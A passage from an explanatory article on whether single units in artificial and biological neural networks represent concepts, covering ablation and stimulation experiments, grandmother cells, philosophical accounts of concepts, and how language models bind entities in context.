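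Other studies found more stability. Nandan and others reported that over 80% of the units shared by several GPT-2 models persisted between two points in training. In Pythia models, Yao and others found that the circuit for subject-verb agreement shrank from 555 units to a few dozen, which then mostly stayed the same. These results don't necessarily conflict with Wilam's. Even Wilam's smallest set, the top 1%, contained about 1,475 units, so a handful of dedicated units could have stayed the same while most of the rest changed.

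Wilam's study covers one model and one programming language, and the changes it describes happen during training. Once training ends, the connections are fixed, so a given input always produces the same activations. But further training may make a description of a unit incorrect, even if the model's answers stay the same.

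## What happens when a unit is removed or switched on?

To find out how a network uses a unit's activity, an experimenter has to change that activity, which is easy in an artificial network. Ablation fixes the unit's activation at zero or some other value for every input and leaves the rest of the network alone. The experimenter then reruns the test images and compares the network's answers before and after ablation.

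### What each result would mean

Suppose we ablate a unit that responds to cats. The table shows what we might conclude.

| What gets worse | Most obvious reason | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Only cats | The network uses the unit to recognise cats | The unit detects something that only the cats in the test set have, such as a kind of fur |
| Cats, foxes and rabbits | The network uses the unit for something broader | The unit has several unrelated uses |
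| Everything | The unit does some general job | Later layers never normally receive the fixed value |
| Nothing | The network doesn't use the unit | Other units do the same job |

The last row causes the most trouble. A network might have two identical cat units, each with an activation of 1 for cats and 0 for everything else, and answer "cat" when their sum exceeds 0.5. Removing either unit would not change the answer, so someone testing one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters, but removing both would stop the network from recognizing cats. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warn in *Selectivity considered harmful* that such redundancy can make an important property look useless. Removing units in groups would help, but a layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs and more than 22 million groups of three, so experimenters need a way to choose which groups to test.

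Switching a unit on tests whether it is enough to produce an answer. If we hold either of the two cat units at 1 while the network processes a picture of a sofa, the network outputs "cat", so each unit is enough, though neither is necessary.

### Zero or the average?

Setting a unit to zero can disrupt more than the information it carries. Suppose a unit's activation is 9 for a cat and 5 for anything else. Later layers have always received at least 5 from it, so a zero could upset their response to every image. If one image in 40 shows a cat, the unit's average is 5.1. Fixing the unit at that average removes the information about cats and disturbs little else. For a unit that is at 0 whenever there is no cat, zero is the better choice, because the average would add a weak cat signal to every image.

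Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared the two methods on networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, including cats. Replacing activations with their averages did more damage than setting them to zero, possibly because units in such networks can't have negative activations and are often at zero anyway.

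Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these methods on one scale. They take two inputs that differ only in the property of interest. If the unit's activation is a₁ for the original input and a₂ for its partner, and m is the midpoint between them, then setting the activation to v amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(v − m) / (a₁ − a₂)

A dose of 1 leaves the unit as it was, 0 removes the difference between the two inputs, and −1 gives the unit its value for the partner. For the unit above, with a cat as the original and a dog as the partner, m is 7. Setting the unit to its average of 5.1 is a dose of −0.95, which is almost its value for a dog. Setting it to zero is a dose of −3.5, far beyond anything a dog would produce. Two experimenters who both say they removed this unit may therefore have done very different things to the network.

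### Do selective units matter more than others?

Morcos and colleagues used ablation to test whether selective units are the important ones in three networks, trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each unit, they calculated a class selectivity index, which compares its mean activation for the class that activates it most with its mean for the other classes. Then they set the unit to zero and measured how much worse the network performed on the whole test set.

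In the digit network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, which is close to zero. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers produced most of this negative correlation. In the later layers, where we would look for a cat unit, selectivity made no difference. Measuring a unit's information about all the classes, instead of its selectivity for one, gave similar results.

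Morcos and colleagues also found that networks forced to memorise random labels depended more on individual units than networks that had learned real categories. Among 200 networks trained on the same photographs, removing units did less harm to the five that did best on new images than to the five that did worst. They concluded that trying to understand networks through their most selective units "may be misleading".

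Three months later, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy hides the damage from removing a unit. Their main network sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place. If it could no longer recognise one kind at all, its overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.27 percentage points.

One of the network's units responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class. A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of the overall loss, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but a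 good predictor of the largest loss in any one class.

Zhou and colleagues considered the two sets of results compatible. Their arithmetic works well for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. It explains less about the digits and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each, because losing one class could lower overall accuracy by as much as 10 points. The damage to one class may have been smaller in those networks, or gains in other classes may have offset it.

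The bed unit detects something that helps to identify several kinds of room, not just bedrooms, and the network could still recognise many bedrooms without it. Removing the five most important units for a class lowered that class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units made hardly any difference. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes a similar mixture, in which some units matter for most classes, some for particular classes and some not at all.

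### Ski resorts, trees and doors

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) took the analysis of small groups further. They used another network that recognises 365 kinds of scene and ranked the 512 units of its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on a given class. They ranked the units using one set of images and tested the ranking on another. The test was a yes-or-no question, such as whether the image shows a ski resort, on which guessing scores 50%.

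The four most important units for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, trees and houses.

| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | Not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The 20 units were therefore necessary and nearly sufficient for recognising ski resorts. The pattern held across all the classes. On average, removing the top 20 units for a class lowered its accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

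This is strong evidence that the network uses these units, and that it recognises a ski resort from a combination of simpler things, most of which also occur in other scenes. The units that best matched a nameable concept tended to be important for many classes, while units that mattered for only one class or none were harder to interpret. So a unit for "tree" helps the network recognise ski resorts, parks and forests, much as Barlow expected of his cardinal cells.

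The team also worked with a network that generates pictures of churches. In this network, a unit's activity comes before the picture, so changing that activity shows what the unit contributes to the picture. Switching off the 20 units that best matched trees removed 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 images. The buildings stayed the same, and where a tree had stood in front of a wall, the generator filled in the wall and its windows.

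Switching on 20 door units added a door at the chosen spot, in a size and style that suited the building. This worked best where there was already a window, and almost never in the sky or on a tree. Activating the units was enough to produce a door only where the rest of the network's activity allowed one. Such units were also not strictly necessary for producing their objects. The generator often drew large windows while a window-specific unit was inactive, and removing the tree units left almost half of the tree pixels in place.

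### Training a network without selective units

All these experiments change a network that has already learned to rely on the units it has. Leavitt and Morcos wanted to know whether a network needs selective units in the first place. They trained networks to minimise

classification error − α × average selectivity

where the second term uses the class selectivity index. If α is negative, the network can reduce the total by making its units less selective. A positive α encourages selectivity.

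Training a network to have less selective units made it over 2% more accurate on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the researchers could cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20, to nearly zero, with a loss of about 2%. Encouraging selectivity made every network perform worse. In the networks trained against selectivity, the most selective combinations of units the researchers could find had also become less selective, so the training had not just moved selectivity from single units to combinations.

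A network can therefore classify images of cats well without any hidden unit that strongly prefers cats. That counts against the idea that recognition requires such units, but ordinary networks may still use the ones they develop. The index also covers only the classes in the training labels, so a unit for snow or fur can score low and still help with classification in the way Bau's team found.

Selectivity may also be more useful at some stages of training than others. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that it matters in the first rounds. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) mentions a 2018 study in which removing many units in succession, instead of just one, suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial. We would expect this if selective units have spare copies.

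### The sentiment neuron

The best-known single unit in an early language model responds to whether a text is favourable. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels showing which reviews were positive. They then trained a simple classifier to classify film reviews as positive or negative from the units' activations, and noticed that one unit contributed far more than the rest. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units.

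They also held the unit at 1 or −1 while the network wrote new reviews. At 1 the reviews were positive ("Best hammock ever!"), and at −1 they were negative, though some still contained a positive sentence.

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) removed the sentiment neuron from the activations available to a classifier. The classifier did only slightly worse, and in some cases better. A classifier that used 100 random units did better than one that used the sentiment neuron. Donnelly and Roegiest also found that the activations depended heavily on the end of a text, which is a weakness in a summary of a whole review.

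These results are consistent because the unit is almost enough to classify a review, but the same information is available elsewhere, so a classifier can do without it. The classifier is a separate program, so removing the unit from its input doesn't test whether the language model needs the unit when it writes. Radford and colleagues tested the model's writing and found that the unit affects it. Judged by whether the model uses it, this unit is one of the better candidates for a unit that represents something, even though other units carry the same information. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that in a range of later models, a single feature direction carries most of the information about sentiment and affects what the models do.

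### Knowledge neurons

In 2022 Dai and colleagues looked for units that store individual facts, such as which city is the capital of Ireland. They had BERT fill in the missing word in several phrasings of the same fact and kept the units that contributed to the answer across phrasings, usually about four per fact. They called these units knowledge neurons. Setting their activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by about 31%.

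Niu and colleagues disputed the name in 2024. The same method also picked out units for grammar, such as agreement between "this" or "these" and the following noun, and a rule of grammar isn't a fact about the world. Changing the units shifted the probabilities but often failed to change the model's answer. If an answer's probability falls by 29%, from 0.60 to 0.43, it often remains the model's first choice. Methods for editing a fact also did poorly when the researchers asked for the edited fact with a synonym or in the opposite direction. Niu and colleagues concluded that the units affect which word the model produces but do not hold knowledge.

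Their objection to the word "knowledge" seems right. Someone who learns that a city is no longer a capital will also answer related questions differently, so changing a unit that stored the fact should change those answers too. But the original experiment shows that a handful of units can measurably affect one answer.

### Removing hundreds of units from a language model

Most recent experiments on language models remove large sets of units rather than single ones. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion adjustable connections, on 46 tasks in four domains. They paired each problem with a nearly identical one that has a different answer, such as "the key is" and "the keys are". They then estimated how much each unit would change the answer if it took its activation from the partner problem.

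For each task, they chose the top 0.1% of units, which would be about 460 units even in Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. They replaced these units' values with those from the partner problem and tested the model on all the other tasks.

| Domain of the removed units | Loss of accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
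| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Without the language units, the models made grammatical mistakes but could still mostly reason. Without the units for physical reasoning, they wrote grammatical sentences but reached wrong conclusions. Using zero or the average instead of the partner's value gave similar results.

The clear separation is between whole domains. The top units for two tasks in the same domain overlapped by only 12.9% on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains, so even two language tasks relied on mostly different units. Finding a set of units that matters for language in general also does not show whether any one of them stands for a word or a concept.

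### Roles that seem to have no neurons

In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four small language models, the largest with 57 million connections outside its vocabulary table, and searched for units that respond to a particular role in a sentence. In "The dog took a long walk in the park", the dog is the agent and the park is the location. For each role, they removed up to 20 units per layer and used an F1 score to measure how well the model could pick out the words that fill that role.

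Removing the units for time lowered the score for time by 2.4 to 4.9 points in all four models. Removing the units for agents lowered the score for agents by 2.9 and 1.9 points in the two smallest models, but raised it by 1.9 and 14.4 points in the two largest. In two other families of models, which the researchers tested five times each, the loss from removing agent units also shrank or became a gain as model size increased. Removing the units for location and manner (how something was done) had little or no effect, and Griffiths and Musolesi suggest that these roles have no specialised units or are spread over many.

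The evidence for that suggestion is weak. Before the ablation, the models scored only 0 to 3.6% for location and 0 to 3.8% for manner. The location scores had so little room to fall that the test could not have detected location units even if they existed. Griffiths and Musolesi also trained each model further after removing the units, so it could have learned the task in some other way. The results for time are more informative because removing the units still had an effect after this further training, although each result comes from a single run.

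### The most active units are not always the most important

Researchers can remove the units that are most active for what they are studying, or they can estimate how much each unit affects the output and remove those with the largest effect. They usually estimate the effect by multiplying a unit's activation by how sensitive the model's error is to that activation. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, compared the two methods in a search for units specific to Chinese and to English.

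The researchers first chose units by their estimated effect. Removing the Chinese units hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models they tested, but removing the English units had a clear selective effect in only five. They also chose units by activity in nine of the models, and removing them had a selective effect in seven of the nine for each language. Whether a model appeared to have units for English therefore depended on how the researchers looked for them. A unit can be very active for English text and still make little difference to what the model writes.

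Wu and colleagues also switched single units on. They picked the unit that responded most selectively to a concept, such as Paris, and held it at a high value. The text got worse but didn't become about Paris. Adding a feature direction for Paris, which changes many units at once, made the model mention the Eiffel Tower in an unrelated story while still writing fluently.

Part of the problem was that the units were less selective than they had seemed. On the examples used to choose them, a typical unit's activations for its concept and for other text were about six standard deviations apart. On new examples the gap was about two, presumably because some units had been picked partly by luck.

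### When other units seem to compensate

When researchers remove part of a language model, other parts often change their activity and make up for some of the loss, an effect called self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues propose a simpler explanation for this than that the model detects the damage and responds to it.

Researchers had four models judge whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in a single detail. They then gave one or two units the activations those units had for the other statement in the pair. In Llama 3 8B, one unit accounted for 52.7% of the model's preference for the correct verdict. In each of the other three models, a pair of units accounted for between 53.9% and 56.6%. The effect in Llama 3 8B is unusually large for one unit out of roughly 460,000, and few recent results concern single units instead of large sets.

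The researchers then changed the dose λ applied to these main units and measured how much other units further along contributed to the correct verdict. The contribution E followed a straight line:

E = c + gλ

Here c and g are constants for each unit. Suppose c is 1 and g is −3. In the intact model, λ is 1 and the unit contributes −2, which counts against the correct verdict. If an experimenter removes the main unit's signal, λ is 0 and the contribution becomes 1. The contribution rises because the unit has less signal to oppose, not because the unit has started to compensate for the loss. Ahmad and colleagues call such units counterweights.

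Counterweights make ablation underestimate the removed unit's contribution. If the main unit contributes 10 in this example, the two together give 8 before the ablation and 1 after it, a loss of only 7.

Of the 81 units and directions tested, 68 had a contribution that clearly depended on the dose. Fifty-two of these were counterweights, and the other 16 reinforced the main units. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 with a typical error of 9% of the range. The contribution of a unit that switched on only after damage would have stayed flat and then risen suddenly. The share of counterweights may be lower elsewhere, because the team tested only units whose connections favour or suppress words for truth and falsity. But for this task, counterweights explain the apparent repair without any mechanism for detecting damage.

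### Has anyone forgotten only their grandmother?

Strokes, injuries and disease remove neurons from human brains, but researchers can't choose which ones. Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, argue that if recognition depended on dedicated cells, some patients should have lost the ability to recognise just one familiar person or object. They knew of no such case. A review of 79 case studies found losses of broad categories, mostly of living things, and people with prosopagnosia can't recognise faces in general, including familiar ones.

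They accept that very selective neurons exist but doubt that these neurons contribute to recognition. They compare such a neuron to a light on a food machine that turns green whenever the machine serves salad. Unplugging the light would not affect the meal. They think it most likely that the selective cells do connect to the neurons that control behaviour, but that a large distributed population does too and would be enough on its own.

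Their other evidence comes from monkeys that had learned to tell pictures of trees from pictures of other things. A program using the activity of 219 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex could identify the category 83% of the time. Its accuracy did not change significantly without the 57 neurons that responded only to trees or only to other things, but it fell sharply without 49 neurons that responded to both, though more strongly to one.

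The monkeys kept all their neurons and only the program lost data, so this was not an ablation. The result shows that the selective neurons carried little information that the others lacked, but it does not show whether the monkeys' brains used those neurons. None of the selective neurons responded to every picture in its category. A real grandmother cell for trees would have done so, and its data would presumably have been very useful to the program.

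Defenders of grandmother cells can explain why we don't see patients who have lost the concept of only one person or object: each concept may have many duplicate cells. Bowers's version of the theory and Lettvin's story both allow for duplicates. Suppose that 50,000 cells are dedicated to your grandmother and are scattered among the cells for everyone else. Damage to 90% of the region would leave about 5,000 cells for her and the same number for each other person. Damage extensive enough to destroy all of her cells would also destroy nearly all of the others. Removing only hers would require finding them one by one, as the surgeon Akakhievitch does in Lettvin's story.

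Thomas and French answer that cells for similar things usually lie together in the cortex, so a small area of damage should sometimes destroy a whole set. They add that Alzheimer's disease, which spreads gradually, should do the same at some point. This argument is reasonable for the inferior temporal cortex, where neighbouring cells do have similar preferences, but it doesn't work for the medial temporal lobe, where concept cells lie next to cells that respond to unrelated things. The lack of patients who have lost the concept of just one person is therefore evidence against a cluster of cells for each person, but not against scattered ones. A shared sparse code also predicts that there will be no such patients, so their absence doesn't help to decide between the two theories.

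In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus and surrounding tissue on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could form hardly any lasting new memories, but he still recognised people who had been familiar to him before the operation. Concept cells in the hippocampus therefore can't be the only neurons that let someone recognise a familiar face. They may matter more for forming memories that involve that person.

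### Making single neurons fire

In 2008, Houweling and Brecht trained rats to respond when a weak current stimulated the part of the cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. They then made individual neurons fire, one at a time. The rats responded more often than in trials without stimulation, but the effect was small, with an extra response in about 5% of trials on average. It varied greatly between neurons and tended to be stronger for those that inhibit other cells.

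So one neuron's activity can influence what an animal does. But the rats had learned to report any unusual activity in that area, and their responses don't tell us what the neuron stood for.

In 2019, Carrillo-Reid and colleagues trained mice to lick when they saw a certain pattern of moving stripes, and identified a group of neurons in the visual cortex that became active together for this pattern. They then used light to switch on chosen neurons. Activating just two of the group improved the mice's performance, and could make them lick even with no stripes on the screen. Activating neurons unrelated to the pattern made the mice worse at the task.

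The researchers chose the two neurons because their activity tended to set off the rest of the group. The behaviour changed when the whole group became active, so the two neurons were not grandmother cells for the stripes. A few neurons can be enough to bring back a pattern that many neurons represent together.

Later experiments also stimulated small groups of neurons. In 2020 Dalgleish and colleagues found that mice needed about 14 active neurons in the whisker area to notice the stimulation, and that their performance stopped improving at about 37. That year, Robinson and colleagues stimulated a few place cells that represented the spot in a virtual corridor where a mouse expected a reward, and the mouse tended to behave as if it had arrived there. Of these experiments, this one is the most like switching on a concept, because the cells stood for a particular place and the mouse acted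 accordingly.

For a human concept cell, the equivalent would be to make one fire and ask the patient who comes to mind. The wires that record from these cells are poorly suited to this because current through them affects many cells near the tip. Even if stimulating a single cell made a patient think of Jennifer Aniston, the experimenter would have to check whether that cell had produced the thought alone or by activating a larger group, as the two neurons did in the mice.

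## Why might a cat detector not be enough for reasoning about cats?

Suppose a unit passes every test described so far. It is active for cats in photographs, drawings and text, and for hardly anything else. Later layers use its activity as evidence of a cat, and its training settles the disjunction problem, so that it represents "cat" rather than "cat or small fox". The network can then sort things into cats and non-cats. Someone who has the concept of a cat can also think that cats are animals, that this one is asleep, that there is no cat in the room, or that the sofa would be more damaged if the cat were a dog.

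A cat detector has trouble representing the thought that there is no cat in the room. Its inactivity can't stand for that thought, because the unit is also inactive when the camera is covered. If the unit became active whenever the system considered whether there was a cat, its activity would no longer mean that a cat was present. Something else would have to distinguish "there is a cat" from "there is no cat" and "if there were a cat". Lovering and Pavlick (2022) make a similar point about rain in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*. Someone who thinks "if it were raining" is thinking about rain when it isn't raining.

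People can also have a concept without being able to detect the things it applies to. The philosopher Hilary Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet he knew that they were different kinds of tree and could wonder which one was in a garden. Conversely, a cat flap that reads microchips identifies a particular cat almost perfectly, but presumably has no thoughts about it.

### Thoughts that come in families

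In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a condition on thought called the Generality Constraint. If you can think that *a* is F, you must also have what it takes to think that *a* is G, for every property G you can conceive of. You must also be able to think that *b* is F, for anything else *b* you can think about. So if you can think that Tibbles is asleep and that Rex is hungry, you can also think that Rex is asleep and that Tibbles is hungry. Evans exempted combinations that make no sense.

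A network might have one unit for sleeping cats and another for hungry dogs. Both could work perfectly even if the network could not represent a sleeping dog. Under Evans's constraint, such a network does not think that a cat is asleep, even when the first unit is active. Separate units for "cat" and "asleep" could satisfy the constraint, but only if the network can combine each of them with everything else it represents. Because the constraint concerns a thinker's abilities as a whole, recording from the cat unit alone could not show that the network satisfies it.

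Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a related argument against neural networks in 1988. They observed that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and called this property of thought systematicity. Their explanation was that the two thoughts have the same parts, arranged differently. They then imagined a network with units labelled "A and B", "A" and "B". If the first unit activates the other two, the network correctly infers both A and B from "A and B". But the labels are there only for the reader. The first unit has no part that stands for B, so someone could also build a network that infers A but never B. In the same way, a unit labelled "black cat" has no part that means "cat".

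Lovering and Pavlick cite another of Fodor and Pylyshyn's examples. If turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris. To draw this conclusion, a system has to treat "rabbits" as the same thing in both premises. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that two similar representations would not be enough.

They accepted that a network could implement a system of structured symbols. But they objected that nothing about networks in general guarantees systematic thought, so if a network is systematic, that needs a further explanation. Asking for that explanation is fair, but it doesn't show that networks can't reason.

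### Fodor's pet fish

Fodor went further in 1998 and argued that no concept, not even "red", is even partly a capacity to recognise things. His argument starts from the fact that concepts combine, so anyone who has the concepts "pet" and "fish" already has what they need for "pet fish". If having a concept meant being able to recognise good examples of it, anyone who could recognise good examples of pets and of fish could also recognise good examples of pet fish. But they may not be able to, because typical pets are dogs and cats, typical fish are more like trout, and a typical pet fish is a goldfish, which resembles neither.

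Suppose a pet unit activates at 0.9 for a dog and 0.5 for a goldfish, and a fish unit activates at 0.9 for a trout and 0.6 for a goldfish. A goldfish is an excellent example of a pet fish, so its score for "pet fish" should be near 1. But the lower of the goldfish's two activations is 0.5, their average is 0.55 and their product is 0.3.

A yes-or-no detector seems able to handle the goldfish with thresholds. If anything that scores above 0.4 for "pet" counts as a pet, and anything that scores above 0.4 for "fish" counts as a fish, the goldfish counts as both. The example therefore seems to be a bigger problem for the view that a concept is a typical example than for such a detector. But thresholds don't help with "toy cat", since a toy cat may activate the cat unit strongly and still isn't a cat. They also don't help with "not a cat" or "the cat we used to have".

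### How much of a concept is detection?

Many psychologists think ordinary concepts consist largely of something like detection. In the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch and others found that people consider some members of a category better examples than others, and are quicker to agree that a robin is a bird than that a penguin is. In prototype theory, a concept is a summary of typical features, and things belong to the category to the degree that they match it. A unit that adds up evidence from whiskers, fur and pointed ears computes a similar kind of match.

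Typicality also affects how people reason. In 1975 Lance Rips told volunteers that one species of animal on an island had a disease and asked how many members of the other species would have it. They expected the disease to be more widespread when the infected species was typical. This is probably the best evidence that people use graded similarity to think about a category, not just to sort things into it.

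A graded response doesn't prove that the concept is graded. In 1983 Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman found that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, although they know both are odd. People can also overrule their own detectors. The psychologist Frank Keil told children about a raccoon that a doctor had altered to look and smell like a skunk. Younger children tended to say it was now a skunk, while older ones said it was still a raccoon.

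Detection therefore seems to be a large part of how people use the concept "cat" day to day. But the older children must have had some idea, independent of appearance, of what makes an animal a raccoon, and a unit that responds to appearance can't supply that idea.

### A black cat and a white dog

Combining concepts can be difficult even when every detector works perfectly. Suppose a network has four units, for "cat", "dog", "black" and "white". A picture of a black cat beside a white dog activates all four, and so does a picture of a white cat beside a black dog. The activity is identical in both cases, so later stages can't determine from these units which animal is black.

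Researchers call this the binding problem. We can tell exactly which four properties are present but not which of them belong together, and making the units more selective or more invariant wouldn't help. The problem differs from the superposition catastrophe, which a localist code like this one avoids.

For a picture of a cat and a dog, a network could track position. If "black" and "cat" are both active for the left half of the image, the cat is probably black. But this fails when the animals overlap, and it doesn't apply to a sentence about them or to the memory of a conversation about them.

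Another solution is to give each combination its own unit. Two animals and two colours need only four units, for black cats, white cats, black dogs and white dogs. But with 1,000 kinds of animal and ten options each for colour, size, posture and place, there are 10 million combinations. Relations between animals add many more. If any kind can chase any kind, including its own, there are a million combinations for chasing alone. With 1,000 verbs there are a billion, about as many as the neurons in the medial temporal lobe. If each of the two animals can also have any of ten colours, there are 100 billion, more than the number of neurons in the whole brain.

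Even if there were enough units, the network would have to learn separately for each one that the animal it stands for has whiskers. People also understand "green cat" immediately, before any unit could have learned to respond to green cats.

### Multiplying instead of adding

In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed recording combinations by multiplication, using what mathematicians call a tensor product. Each thing is a list of numbers, and binding two things means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other. Let "cat" be (0.6, 0.8), "dog" (0.8, −0.6), "black" (1, 0) and "white" (0, 1). Adding all four lists gives (2.4, 1.2) for both scenes. Multiplying each animal by its own colour and then adding the two products gives different results for the two scenes:

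| Unit | What it multiplies | Black cat, white dog | White cat, black dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First colour number × first animal number | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | First colour number × second animal number | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| 3 | Second colour number × first animal number | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 4 | Second colour number × second animal number | −0.6 | 0.8 |

To find the cat's colour, a later stage multiplies the values of units 1 and 2 by the corresponding numbers for "cat" and adds the products, then does the same with units 3 and 4. In the first scene, this gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1 and 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. The result is (1, 0), which stands for black. In the second scene, it is (0, 1), which stands for white.

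An experimenter who recorded only from unit 1 while presenting one animal at a time would find an activation of 0.6 for a black cat, 0.8 for a black dog and 0 for anything white. The unit would look like a detector for black animals. The experimenter would see no sign in these responses that it also helps three other units record which animal is which colour.

This example needs four units, the same number as giving each combination its own unit. The method saves units when there are more things to represent. If each animal, role and verb is a list of 50 numbers, 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 units can record any animal in any role for any verb. The disadvantage is interference. The lists for a thousand animals can't all be at right angles to each other in 50 dimensions, so the answers become less exact, especially when the units record many combinations at once.

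### Who is chasing whom?

The same table works for "the cat chases the dog" if we replace "black" with the role of chaser, (1, 0), and "white" with the role of being chased, (0, 1). The third column then represents the cat chasing the dog, and the last column the dog chasing the cat. The two sentences use the same parts, as Fodor and Pylyshyn required, and a system that can represent one can represent the other.

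Two cats are harder to represent than one. Suppose a black cat is asleep and a white cat is awake. If we bind both colours to "cat" and then ask for the cat's colour, the answer is (1, 1), which could equally mean a single black-and-white cat. We also can't find out which cat is asleep. A single unit for "cat" has the same problem, because it can't be active separately for each cat. Doubling its activation might show that there are two cats, but not which properties belong to which cat.

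One solution is to give each animal a temporary label that has nothing to do with its species, and to bind everything to that label, including the fact that it is a cat:

first × (cat + black + asleep) + second × (cat + white + awake)

If we look up everything bound to "first", we get a black cat that is asleep. To record that the white cat chases the black one, we would bind "second" to the role of chaser and "first" to the role of being chased.

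### Four tests for concepts

Lovering and Pavlick turned parts of Fodor's theory into tests for neural networks. Fodor required, among other things, that concepts apply to things in the world, that they can be parts of thoughts and of other concepts, and that they affect what a thinker does. The test pictures showed rectangles, ovals or polygons in a row, a column or a ring, with clean or fuzzy outlines. Each of the 18 combinations had a made-up name such as "dax". The researchers tested five image networks, three of them already trained on other pictures.

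| Test | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | The name depends on the properties that define it | Passed |
| Reuse | One procedure finds "row" in every combination that includes it | Passed |
| Modularity | Removing "row" leaves "oval" and "fuzzy" intact | Passed |
| Causation | Removing "row" disrupts only the names that depend on it | Failed |

The method may partly explain the failure. The researchers removed only the single direction that best distinguished a property, so some information about it could have remained. But the three successes don't show that the networks could solve the binding problem, because all the shapes in a picture had the same properties, so the networks didn't have to track which properties belonged to which shape. Lovering and Pavlick note that their tests don't cover cases in which order matters.

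### How language models keep Alice with France

Today's language models reason well, which they couldn't do if they lost track of who did what. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that Meta's LLaMA models keep track using labels much like "first" and "second". They gave the version with 30 billion connections short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then asked which city each person lives in.

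Their hypothesis was that the model adds matching labels to the activations at the two words of a pair. For pair number k:

activation at the name = name + bₖ

activation at the country = country + cₖ

They estimated the difference between c₁ and c₂ by averaging over many texts, so that the particular countries cancelled out. They could then swap the labels of the two countries without changing the countries themselves, and they did the same for the names.

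| Labels swapped | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| Names | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping either pair of labels made the model say that Alice lived in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping both pairs restored the right answers, which is hard to explain unless the model matches labels. Random changes of the same kind had almost no effect. A perfect detector for "Thailand" would not have helped predict these errors, because the countries in the text stayed the same.

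Adding colours to animals did not work, but adding labels works here because the model keeps a separate list of activations for every word. If we added up the activations for the whole text, the labels would no longer show which person belonged with which country.

Two pairs are very few, and later work found a more complicated picture. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion connections. In one example, a text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In a second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activations at the end of the second text into the model while it processed the first.

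If the copied activations carry the position "second pair", the model should now answer "jam". If they carry "Ann", it should answer "ale", and if they point directly to the answer, "pie". All three answers occurred. In longer texts, with 20 groups of three linked items instead of four pairs, position determined the answer near the beginning and the end. In the middle, it explained only about 20% of the answers, and the other two mechanisms contributed more. A formula combining the three mechanisms matched the model's predicted probabilities with 95% agreement.

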